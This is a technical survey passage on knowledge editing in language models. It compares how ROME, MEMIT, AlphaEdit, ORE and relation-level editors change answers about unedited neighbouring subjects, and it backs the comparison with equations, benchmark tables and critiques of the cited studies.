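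ROME failed on about 5 per cent of single edits in this model and worked best in the first layer. Shared name endings should do the most harm there, because names with the same last token have identical keys in the first layer of both Pythia and GPT-J.

Iofinova and Alistarh measured damage by the model's accuracy on its remaining facts. That accuracy would barely change even if the model lost every fact about the twelve subjects that share the edited subject's second token, because they make up only 0.01 per cent of the 120,000 subjects. Testing those twelve separately would show whether the edit had affected them.

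## The same question in similar and dissimilar wording

The experiments on artificial facts used only one sentence pattern, so they can't show whether an edit affects other subjects more when a question repeats the edit's wording. A 2026 study of how shared words affect language models' internal vectors tested this on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. About half of the model's answers about other subjects had changed whether or not the question matched the edit's wording, though somewhat more had changed when it did. AlphaEdit was designed to prevent such changes, so the result depends on where its protection fails.

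### AlphaEdit's protection for stored facts

MEMIT minimises the sum of its errors on new and old facts, so it has to trade one off against the other. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the error on old facts out of this sum and instead allows only changes that should not affect those facts.

The procedure starts with a sample of facts that the model should keep. Fang and colleagues draw 100,000 facts at random from Wikipedia and place their keys side by side in a matrix $K_0$. They then compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each eigenvalue measures how strong the sampled keys' components are along the corresponding direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means that none of the keys has a component along it.

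The unused directions become the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and the projection is $P = \hat U\hat U^T$. Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its components in the used directions and keeps the rest. Sampled keys have components only in the used directions, so $PK_0 = 0$, and adding $\Delta P$ to the weights doesn't change the layer's output for those keys, however large $\Delta$ is.

Among the changes of this form, AlphaEdit chooses the one that best fits the new facts while staying small and leaving earlier edits alone:

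$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}.$$

As in MEMIT, $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ the differences between the wanted and current values. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty on large changes. The projection also removes part of the edited subject's own key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that an edit can be weak if its key lies mostly in directions that the projection removes.

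### Keys that remain exposed

Suppose each key has two numbers and the second is 0 in every sampled key. The projection then keeps only the second number. An edit with key $(1,1)$ has no effect on a subject with key $(1,0)$, but a subject outside the sample with key $(1,0.3)$ has an overlap of 0.3 with the projected edit key.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that, with real keys, $K_0K_0^T$ typically has no eigenvalue of exactly zero. The sampled keys use every direction at least a little, so a strict projection would allow no edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as empty if its eigenvalue is below a small cut-off, which Fang and colleagues give as 0.01. The sampled keys still have small components in these directions, so each edit slightly changes the layer's output for those keys. Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B and found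 that it kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection.

The cut-off seems to leave almost every direction open to edits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions exceed it in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. A key in this model has 14,336 entries, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix. Switching the projection off barely changed edit success or neighbourhood scores in most of the settings they tried. Changing the strength of the penalty on large edits had a much greater effect. A lower cut-off, which protects more directions, improved the neighbourhood score but sharply reduced edit success.

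If $P$ is close to the identity, the key overlap is close to $k_e^Tk_j / k_e^Tk_e$, the overlap without whitening. AlphaEdit removes a few very common directions but, unlike ROME, does not rescale the others. Two subjects that share a fairly common feature can therefore still have a sizeable overlap under AlphaEdit.

The protection is also limited to the model as it was before the first edit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, stress that the guarantee covers one fixed sample of keys. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8, and a change in layer 4 alters the keys that later layers compute. After many edits, the sample may no longer match the keys that the model uses.

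### One neighbour, two wordings

The researchers who compared wordings took their facts from CounterFact and made the 2,000 edits in sequence with AlphaEdit's default settings. They asked about the same neighbours in two ways. For the similar version, they put the neighbour's name into the sentence used for the edit. For the dissimilar version, they had GPT-5.2 mini rewrite each neighbour's question in three ways, keeping the meaning but avoiding the edit's words as far as possible.

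For example, one CounterFact prompt is "Justin Fleming was originally from", and one of the neighbours is Andrew Durante. The similar prompt is "Andrew Durante was originally from", and a dissimilar one might be "The birthplace of Andrew Durante is". The neighbour prompts for 2,000 edits would give up to 20,000 questions, but the researchers don't state how many they used.

They compared the model's predictions for the next token before and after all the edits. Most of their measures consider only the likeliest candidates. They took the top 20 tokens from each model, merged the two lists and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the resulting distributions before and after editing and $m$ is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

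$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i q_0(i)\log\frac{q_0(i)}{m(i)} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_1(i)\log\frac{q_1(i)}{m(i)}.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69, with natural logarithms, if they have no tokens in common. *Total variation* is easier to interpret because it is the share of probability that moved from some candidates to others. The last three rows of the table give the share of prompts for which the edited model's top candidates included an edited answer for that relation.

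| Measure | Similar wording | Dissimilar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, top 20 | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Total variation, top 20 | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Edited answer in top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Edited answer in top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Edited answer in top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

Similar wording raised the share of changed answers by about seven percentage points. It also doubled the share of prompts where an edited answer ranked in the top 50, although the difference in the top 20 is too small to be informative. Even with similar wording, an edited answer reached the top 20 on only one prompt in 43, so edited answers could rarely have replaced the original ones.

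Those last three rows exaggerate the spread because they include cases in which the same answer was already a leading candidate before the edits. The figures are still surprisingly low, since even an unedited model, asked about someone's native language, should often have several of CounterFact's edited answers, such as French or English, among its top 50 candidates. The test may therefore have missed some edited answers, perhaps because it searched for the wrong form of the token.

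The rewritten prompts could have caused such a mismatch. The instructions to GPT-5.2 mini required each prompt to end in a space, but Llama 3's tokens usually include the space before a word. If the prompt already ends in a space, Llama 3 has to start the same answer with a different token. The researchers don't mention removing the space. If they left it in, part of the difference between the two columns may be due to the space rather than the wording.

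### Why the edit's own words could matter

When the name comes first, its key doesn't depend on the words that follow, so key overlap at the name can't explain a difference between the model's answers to "Andrew Durante was originally from" and "Andrew Durante hails from".

One possible explanation is that AlphaEdit, like ROME, fits the value to the edit prompt, and therefore to how the model responds to "was originally from". If another subject receives part of the change, the change may have a stronger effect when the prompt uses the same words. The effect could also build up over many edits, because CounterFact reuses its sentence templates, so several of the 2,000 edits probably had the same wording.

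The words after the name also pass through the edited layers, and their keys may be similar whoever the sentence is about. Liu and colleagues found evidence of this in *BetaEdit* by moving edits from the subject's last token to the last token of the prompt, such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama 3, success fell from 96.8 to 54.7 per cent, even with a safeguard for earlier edits. They attribute the fall to many prompts ending in the same words. AlphaEdit doesn't normally write at these words, so they should receive much less of each edit than they did in that test.

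Some of the rewritten prompts put other words before the subject's name, which changes its key. The researchers asked for one rewording that began with the name and two in other forms, but averaged the results over all three. Separate results for the first form would show whether wording matters when the subject's key stays the same.

### Bleeding from one fact or disturbance from 2,000

About half of the answers changed even with dissimilar wording, so most of the change must have a cause other than similar wording. The cause could be edits to similar subjects or a general disturbance of the model. The experiment can't directly separate these two because it measured the model only after all 2,000 edits.

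Small overlaps can add up to a large disturbance. Suppose that every edit adds a change of the same length $L$, that a neighbour receives a fraction $p$ of each, and that the changes point in unrelated directions. After $T$ edits, the neighbour's output has typically moved by

$$pL\sqrt{T}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $T = 2{,}000$, this is $0.89L$, nearly as large as one complete edit, but it doesn't point towards any particular edited answer. It might therefore change many of the model's answers without turning them into the edited ones, as in the table. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also attributes damage from successive edits to unwanted contributions that add up in the output. In Llama 3 8B, a quantity similar to key overlap was much smaller with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, so AlphaEdit seems to reduce this build-up without preventing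 it.

Comparing different numbers of edits also suggests that much of the effect is general disturbance. Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time and checked how often the true answer was the model's top answer for a neighbour. In Llama 3, this share was 22.3 per cent before editing, 19.4 per cent after 300 edits with AlphaEdit and zero after 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan used batches of 100 edits and the more lenient neighbourhood score, which fell from 89.5 per cent to 69.0 after 2,000 edits and 49.5 after 5,000. After 5,000 edits, the success rate on the edits themselves had also dropped to near chance, from 99.3 to 49.0 per cent.

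Making the edits in sequence probably adds to the disturbance. In the single-batch test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, AlphaEdit changed the top token on only 28.8 per cent of neighbour prompts, though that test used the instruction-tuned model and different prompts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why sequential edits do more damage. If the editing method doesn't account for earlier edits, the upper limit on the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. The limit grows only logarithmically if the method does account for them, as AlphaEdit does, and stays constant if the sequential updates exactly reproduce the batch solution. These are worst-case limits, but in the paper's tests AlphaEdit also failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

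Fang and colleagues had reported that 2,000 edits left the distribution of Llama 3's internal vectors almost unchanged. This doesn't contradict the later results, because the distribution over 1,000 prompts can keep its overall shape while the vectors for individual prompts change, and the model's answer to a prompt depends on that prompt's vector.

A model can also be badly damaged without a striking drop in its neighbourhood results. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editor scored near chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit on a Qwen model was one of them, scoring 27.5 per cent. Every edit still succeeded, and the neighbourhood results looked unremarkable.

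An experimenter could isolate bleeding from one fact by making a single edit, asking about its neighbours in both wordings, and restoring the original model before the next edit. The experimenter could measure the general disturbance by asking the model edited 2,000 times about relations that none of the edits concerned.

### Shared words and shared meaning, layer by layer

The editing test followed from a broader study in which the same researchers compared sentences in groups of three. Each group had an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shared many of the original's words but not its meaning. In one group, the original describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the paraphrase describes the building as containing the motorcycle, and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside". At each layer, they counted a failure if the original's vector was closer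 to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's.

The tests used 4,752 groups of image captions and 125,000 comparisons built from CounterFact, where the distractor asks about another subject. The models included Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and two models trained to compare the meanings of texts. Every model had failures at every depth, most often around 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the layers. Later layers separated meanings better. Instruction tuning and training on semantic similarity helped, but neither eliminated the failures.

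The middle layers were also where a linear probe had most difficulty recovering the tokens. Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* similarly found that, in 25 models, a word's identity was prominent early and became harder to recover with depth. Prompts with the same words can evidently stay close together even after the words have become hard to read from the vectors. Tests of word meaning also gave poor results in the middle layers, so the closeness may reflect weak separation of meanings as much as a lasting trace of spelling.

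These findings don't show that the keys of two subjects overlap in the layers AlphaEdit edits. Those layers, 4 to 8, are in the first 30 per cent of Llama 3's 32 layers, before the depth where failures peaked. The comparisons also used vectors for whole sentences, averaged over all tokens or taken from the last one, rather than the key at the end of a name. Similar sentence vectors in the middle layers could still lead the model to treat the two questions alike after the edited layers have shifted the subject's vector. Similarity between prompts affects lookup editors more directly, because they use it to decide whether an edit applies.

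## Capitals, languages and birthplaces: whether some relations bleed more

The comparison of similar and dissimilar wording averaged over many relations, so it can't show whether an edit to someone's native language spreads more easily than an edit to a birthplace. Neighbourhood scores for each relation would show this, but nobody seems to have published a table of them, and the closest thing is a chart from 2022.

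MEMIT's developers made 300 edits in each of the 27 CounterFact relations that have at least 300 facts, one relation at a time. They then plotted each relation's neighbourhood score against its success on reworded prompts. They name two relations in which MEMIT gained on one measure but lost on the other: which company owns a product, and which sport an athlete plays. Every editor they tried had difficulty changing an athlete's sport.

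A low score for one relation would not prove that its edits bleed more, because the unedited model may already have done badly on it. Anyone with the raw results of a CounterFact experiment could calculate how far editing lowered the score for each relation without making new edits, since every record has a code for its relation. The relations are also easy to group. *DocTER* (2023), for example, sorts similar edits into location, profession, language, nationality and others.

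The MEMIT paper also tested mixtures of two relations, with equal numbers of facts from each, in sets of up to 700 facts. One mixture combined people's citizenship with countries' official languages, which have different kinds of subject and answer. Another combined people's citizenship with the places where they worked, which are much more alike. In all four mixtures, MEMIT performed about as well as its average on the two relations separately.

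If edits interfered mainly with other edits to the same relation, the mixtures should have scored above that average, because each fact in a mixture shares its relation with only about half of the others. The result is weak evidence that a shared relation adds little interference. But it measures overall rewriting performance, which could mask a change in the answers about unedited neighbours.

Fang and colleagues also broke down AlphaEdit's results by type of fact. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98 per cent of edits about languages, for example, and on more than 90 per cent even for the hardest types. Those figures combine success on the original and reworded prompts, so they show which types of fact are hard to change but don't measure whether the edits changed answers about other subjects.

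### Tests by type of overlap and by topic

CounterFact's neighbours share both a relation and a true answer with the edited subject, and are often the same kind of thing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, separated some of these similarities. They built 311,142 test cases from Wikidata, covering edits to 1,770 relations. Each case includes a question whose answer should stay the same, which they wrote starting from the edit's subject, relation or answer, or from an unrelated entity, chosen at random.

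In one edit, the poetry collection *Erlösungen* is dedicated to Friedrich Nietzsche, and the question about the same relation is to whom Toyagasaki-jinja, a Japanese shrine, is dedicated. A book and a shrine have little else in common, so this isolates the effect of a shared relation much better than a question about the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. In another edit, an earthquake in 1891 caused the Neodani Fault, and the question, which shares only the answer with the edit, is about the earthquake's coordinates.

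Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. Questions that overlapped with both the edit's answer and its relation were harder to protect than questions that overlapped with its answer alone. Other ways of making the questions more complex usually did no harm and sometimes helped, perhaps because a longer question has proportionally less in common with the edit. A shared relation therefore seems to add to the risk when a question already resembles the edit in another way. The paper's chart averages the results over many relations, so it doesn't show whether "dedicated to" is riskier than "born in".

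The average damage was small. Across all question types, ROME left 95.1 to 96.8 per cent of answers intact, and AlphaEdit left 95.9 to 98.7 per cent. But the test was lenient because an answer counted as intact if it was among the model's top five. A neighbour's answer could fall from first place to fifth without lowering the score.

Chen and colleagues also compared 25 subject areas. Every editor did relatively well at preserving answers in the humanities, and the researchers attribute this to the amount of literary text in the models' training data. If that is right, those answers may have had larger leads over the alternatives before editing. But each subject area contains many relations, and the researchers note that the test questions usually have little to do with their assigned area.

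Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found larger differences between topics. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, uses about 2,000 real mistakes by each of three models. With one method they tested, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, Llama 3 8B kept nearly 80 per cent of its other answers about places but only about 50 per cent of those about art.

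However, these figures are not evidence of bleeding between subjects, because the questions are about another attribute of the edited subject, such as who runs OpenAI after an edit to its chief scientist. The differences between topics also depended heavily on the model. Constrained fine-tuning preserved about 60 per cent of answers about business in Llama 2 7B but almost none in a Mistral model of the same size.

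### A hundred capitals in one batch

Yu and colleagues tested a single relation in their paper on Orthogonal Representation Editing (ORE), an editing method that tries to remove what related edits have in common. They used Gemini 3 to write 200 facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", half in French and half in Chinese, and edited Llama 3 8B with 100 facts at a time. For comparison, they translated 100 zsRE facts with various relations into the same languages.

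MEMIT's edits succeeded on 86 per cent of the varied facts, 71 per cent of the French capitals and 64 per cent of the Chinese ones. In a batch with 50 capitals in each language, the success rate fell to 56 per cent. AlphaEdit also did worse on the capitals.

Yu and colleagues explain that the edits share a concept and a sentence pattern, so their changes overlap and disturb one another. This would be a form of bleeding between edited subjects, where the edit to Japan's capital affects the answer about France, which has its own edit. But they measured only whether the edits worked and didn't ask the model about the capitals of unedited countries.

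Word order might contribute to such an overlap. In French, as in English, the word for "capital" comes before the country, so the key at the end of the country's name can contain the relation too. But Chinese normally puts the country first, so the key can't contain it. MEMIT did even worse on the Chinese facts, so a shared phrase before the name can't be the whole explanation.

The capitals may also have been harder to edit because their names usually appear many times in a model's training data, so the old answers probably had large leads over other answers. Editing the same capitals one at a time would separate the two explanations. If the single edits succeeded much more often than the batch, interference between edits would be the likely cause.

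### Removing the shared direction

ORE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds small trained networks that change its internal vectors. To find the change for one fact, Yu and colleagues run the model on two complete statements, one with its current answer (Watts Humphrey attended Trinity College) and one with the wanted answer (he attended the University of Michigan). The proposed change, $\Delta$, is the difference between the vectors at the ends of the two statements.

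They then collect 2,000 other prompts with a similar structure but different facts. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and keep the first four. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the corrected change is

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - UU^T\Delta.$$

The term $UU^T\Delta$ is the part of the change that lies along the four directions, so subtracting it leaves a change at right angles to all of them. Suppose two edits require the changes $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$, where the first number represents what they share. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Removing the shared part leaves $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.

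ORE's projection acts on the change itself, whereas AlphaEdit's acts on keys to limit which subjects receive the change. ORE's projection would leave the key overlap $p$ the same, so another subject would still receive a fraction $p$ of the edit, but the content of the edit would differ. To limit where the change applies, ORE separately trains a gate to open at the edited subject's tokens and stay closed elsewhere.

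The four directions may not represent what the prompts have in common. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes whatever is the same in every prompt. The directions may instead describe the main differences between prompts, such as which relation each one is about.

ORE's edits succeeded 92 per cent of the time on the capitals. Their average cosine similarity to the four directions was about a sixth of that for MEMIT's edits, which stayed closely aligned with those directions throughout the test. The lower similarity is expected, because ORE's training rewards it, and it doesn't show that removing those directions made the edits work.

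Yu and colleagues tested the projection separately on 1,000 zsRE edits. Removing it lowered edit success from 95.5 to 93.3 per cent and success on reworded questions from 92.2 to 88.8 per cent. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, at 29.0 per cent with the projection and 29.2 without. The projection seems to help the edits a little, but these results give no evidence that it protects other subjects.

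The CounterFact results are more informative about neighbours. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B after batches of 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

| Editor | Reworded prompts, 2,000 edits | Neighbourhood score, 2,000 edits | Reworded prompts, 5,000 edits | Neighbourhood score, 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 69.6 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 92.9 | 67.3 | 75.2 | 84.7 |
| ORE | 92.2 | 83.1 | 96.8 | 76.6 |

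After 2,000 edits, ORE was about as successful as AlphaEdit on reworded prompts, and its neighbourhood score was almost 16 points higher. MEMIT had a higher neighbourhood score than ORE in both batches, but its edits carried over to reworded prompts much less often. On Qwen2.5 7B, ORE's neighbourhood score was higher than MEMIT's by 1.1 points after 2,000 edits and 2.4 points after 5,000. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ORE is weaker at preserving unrelated knowledge because it relies on training penalties rather than strict limits on the weights.

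### Editing at the last word of the relation

Sharing a relation matters much more if the editor writes at the relation instead of the subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Relation Also Knows* to keep an edit from changing other facts about the same subject. For example, when ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model may also start giving British answers about his wife. The key at the end of "Reus" is the same whatever the question, so the edit always applies.

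At the last word of "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the model has processed both the subject and the relation. Liu and colleagues repeated the causal tracing experiment with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one layer's output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability on average, compared with no more than 0.06 elsewhere in the prompt. The effect was similar in GPT-J but far smaller in Llama 2, at 0.06 points compared with 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere. A large effect at this position is partly expected, since the model also produces its answer there.

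They then looked at the 50 words that scored highest for the vector at this token in each layer. The share that were possible answers to the relation, such as names of languages for "is a native speaker of", rose until about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL's 48. Switching off the feed-forward parts reduced this share more than switching off attention did. They therefore edit a feed-forward layer near the point where the share stops rising: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B.

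In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) find a larger role for attention. Their tracing experiments linked relations to attention in the middle and upper layers as well as to the higher feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer may therefore be only one of the places where the model uses the relation, but editing that layer alone can still change answers about other subjects.

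Every question about citizenship can end in the same word, whoever it concerns. At this final word, Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between the keys of neighbour prompts, but only 0.39 for reworded versions of the edited question. The keys depend more on the wording and the relation than on the subject. This is a problem for an editor that should change the answer to the reworded questions and leave the answers to neighbour prompts unchanged.

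Under the bounds on overlap from the Jordan and Bryant case, a neighbour keeps its answer only if its overlap divided by the weakest paraphrase's is less than its lead divided by the whole change the edit has to make. If the overlaps were proportional to the two similarities, the first ratio would be about 1.4, so the neighbour's lead would have to be more than about 1.4 times that change.

### A guard for other subjects

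To protect other subjects, Liu and colleagues collect keys at the last relation token from 20,000 CounterFact prompts. These keys become the columns of a matrix $K_r$. The editor then has to keep the layer's output for them as close as possible to what it was, in addition to ROME's usual restriction on ordinary text. This replaces $C$ in the ROME update with $C + K_rK_r^T$, so the key overlap becomes

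$$p = \frac{k_e^T(C+K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k_j}{k_e^T(C+K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k_e}.$$

The extra term shrinks directions that are common at relation tokens, just as ROME's whitening shrinks directions that are common in text generally. The earlier toy keys $k_e=(1,1)$ and $k_j=(1,0)$ have an overlap of 0.5 when $C$ is the identity matrix. If the collected keys add 9 to only the first diagonal entry of $C$, the overlap falls to $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. The extra term helps only to the extent that the subjects' keys still differ.

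The table shows the percentages after single edits to CounterFact facts. The last column is the share of other facts about the edited subject for which the original answer stayed more probable than the edited one. It starts at 100 because the original answers came from the unedited model.

| Model and place of edit | Reworded prompts | Neighbourhood score | Same subject, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
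| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, subject (ROME) | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, relation without guard | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, relation with guard | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J, subject (ROME) | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, relation without guard | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J, relation with guard | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
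| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 16.1 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, subject (ROME) | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, relation with guard | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Without the guard, the edited answer was more probable than the true one on about 65 per cent of neighbour prompts in GPT-2 XL after a single edit, up from about 21 per cent before it. In GPT-J, the share rose from about 16 to 76 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence that editing one fact can change answers about other subjects with the same relation. In the artificial models trained on random graphs, by contrast, edits at the subject left nearly all facts with the same relation intact.

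The guard reversed most of this damage, but the neighbourhood score was still 10 points lower than in the unedited GPT-2 XL and 18 points lower than in the unedited GPT-J. ROME lowered it by less than five points in both models. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in a smaller test on 50 prompts, editing at the relation in earlier layers was sometimes even worse for neighbours.

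The guard may also work less well on new facts than the test suggests, because Liu and colleagues took the 20,000 protected prompts from the same dataset as the test and don't say whether they excluded the test's own neighbours. The guard made the models' generated text less fluent. The method handles only one edit at a time, and successive edits at the end of the prompt soon began to fail in the *BetaEdit* experiments.

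### Why some relations should flip more easily

Without scores by relation, the algebra of key overlap gives some idea of what to expect, though no experiment has tested the reasoning that follows. A neighbour's answer flips when its overlap $p$ exceeds $c/G$, where $c$ is the true answer's lead and $G$ is the size of the edit, both in logits.

A relation can affect $p$, $c$ and $G$. Its subjects may be very similar, as linebackers are, or as different as a book and a shrine, and this affects $p$. How well the model has learned the relation's facts affects $c$ and $G$.

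Widely known facts should be safer, but by less than their leads suggest, because changing them takes larger edits. Suppose the edited subject and its neighbour both start with a lead of $L$ logits, and the editor makes an edit just large enough to give the new answer a lead of 2.3. The neighbour's answer then flips when the overlap reaches $L/(L+2.3)$, which is 0.30 for a lead of 1 logit, 0.57 for 3 and 0.78 for 8.

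Obscure subjects are most vulnerable when an edit changes the same relation for a famous subject. If the famous subject's old answer led by 8 logits and the obscure subject's leads by 1, an overlap of about 0.1 between the two is enough to change the obscure subject's answer. Birthplaces may fit this pattern, since a model may strongly favour one birthplace for a president but only slightly favour one for a minor politician. The size of the lead probably varies less for capitals of countries.

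Relations with few possible answers also carry a higher risk that an edit will change answers about other subjects. For a given person's birthplace, the model usually assigns a randomly chosen wrong city a much lower probability than the true one. For a native language, the edited answer is more often already plausible, so a smaller change in the model can make it more probable than the true answer.

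Having few possible answers should matter even more in a large batch, because many edits will insert the same answer. Suppose 300 edits change the continent of various places, and 50 of them insert "Asia". If a neighbour has an overlap of 0.02 with each, the 50 edits together push it towards "Asia" about as hard as one full edit. If 300 edits to birthplaces insert 150 different cities twice each, the same overlap produces a push towards any one city of only 0.04 of a full edit. Edits that change "Asia" to something else would partly offset the push towards "Asia", but probably wouldn't cancel it exactly, since some of the edited places will resemble the neighbour more than others.

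These effects can also work against each other. There are few continents, but models have seen so much text about which continent each country is in that most edits may not be strong enough to displace the true answers. An athlete's sport is riskier because it has few common answers and the model may know little about a minor athlete beyond the name. Sport was also one of the two relations in which MEMIT's developers saw the robustness of edits and the preservation of neighbours diverge, although one relation is weak evidence for a general rule.

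## The Louvre and Obama: bleeding when the edited subject is mentioned

CounterFact's neighbour prompts never mention the edited subject, but ordinary text about the Louvre may well go on to mention something else. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues tested this case in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued with "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome".

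Obama and the Louvre are different kinds of things with dissimilar names, so their keys probably don't overlap much. Mentioning the Louvre also raised the logits of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such over-strong associations "loud facts". They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They built a new version of CounterFact to measure that.

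### The edited sentence in front of the question

The new version, CounterFact+, puts the edited sentence in front of each neighbour prompt. For example, one edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the philosopher Montesquieu is one of its neighbours. The CounterFact prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the CounterFact+ version adds the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before it. The correct answer to both prompts is French.

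The table shows neighbourhood scores, as percentages, after single edits.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, plain prompt | GPT-2 XL, edited sentence first | GPT-J, plain prompt | GPT-J, edited sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

A model may answer "English" simply because the word has just appeared in the prompt. The unedited GPT-J (first row) does this often enough to lose 20 points, so a low score after an edit isn't in itself evidence of bleeding. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 4 points lower without the sentence and 30 points lower with it. The drops were 1 and 23 points for MEMIT, and 4 and 9 for constrained fine-tuning.

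Constrained fine-tuning probably did best in this test partly because its edits are weak, as the original ROME experiments showed.

The control is imperfect because the sentence about Darrieux contradicts what the unedited model has learned and agrees with what the edited model has learned, which could make the edited model more likely to repeat "English". A prompt that named Darrieux without naming a language would avoid this, but CounterFact+ has no such prompts.

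With the sentence in front, larger edited models scored higher, but so did larger unedited models. ROME's score was 35 points below the unedited model's in GPT-2 medium, 38 in GPT-2 XL and 30 in GPT-J, so the gap shows little trend with model size.

### What the divergence measure adds

The neighbourhood score compares only two answers, so it would miss a rise in "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also compared the model's whole prediction before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

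$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, where $P$ is the token's probability in the unedited model and $P^*$ is its probability in the edited one. Both models read the same prompt, so if they copy "English" from it equally often, the copying adds nothing to $D$ and needs no separate control.

Putting the edited sentence first multiplied the divergence in GPT-J by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT's divergence grew by the largest factor because it started so low, and even after the increase it was about half of ROME's.

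The absolute values can't be right under the formula as written. The paper gives a divergence of 0.000018 for ROME on GPT-J, which would limit the average change in the gap between the true and edited answers to about 0.6 percentage points. But the paper's figures show a change of 23 points. The researchers probably averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the sum would be about 0.9, which is plausible. The ratios between the values are the same either way.

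### How probable the edited answer becomes

Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test with 10,310 prompts in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024). When the edited sentence was placed before the prompt, editing GPT-J with ROME raised the edited answer's average probability from 4.6 to 26.1 per cent. On plain neighbour prompts, it rose only from 0.3 to 2.5 per cent.

The true answer's probability after the sentence fell by 4.5 percentage points, from 17.1 to 12.6 per cent. The edited answer gained over 21 points, so most of its gain came from words other than the true answer.

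*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) applied the test to seven editors on GPT-J. Scores ranged from 9.5 per cent for constrained fine-tuning to 66.0 per cent for IKE, which supplies the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. The results have no row for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much of each shortfall is due to copying. The test is still in use, for example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

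### Attention drift

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of this bleeding. The study used 1,683 facts, and GPT-4 filtered out neighbours related to the edited subject. When the edited sentence came before the prompt, GPT-J edited with ROME gave the edited answer an average probability of 24.9 per cent and the true answer 10.5 per cent.

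One edit changed the footballer Vicente Engonga's position from midfielder to goaltender. The test prompt stated the edited fact, then introduced another midfielder with the words "Radoslaw Kaluzny, the". The unedited GPT-J described Kaluzny as "the coach of the team", while the edited model described him as "the former goaltender of the Kamloops Blazers", a Canadian ice hockey team.

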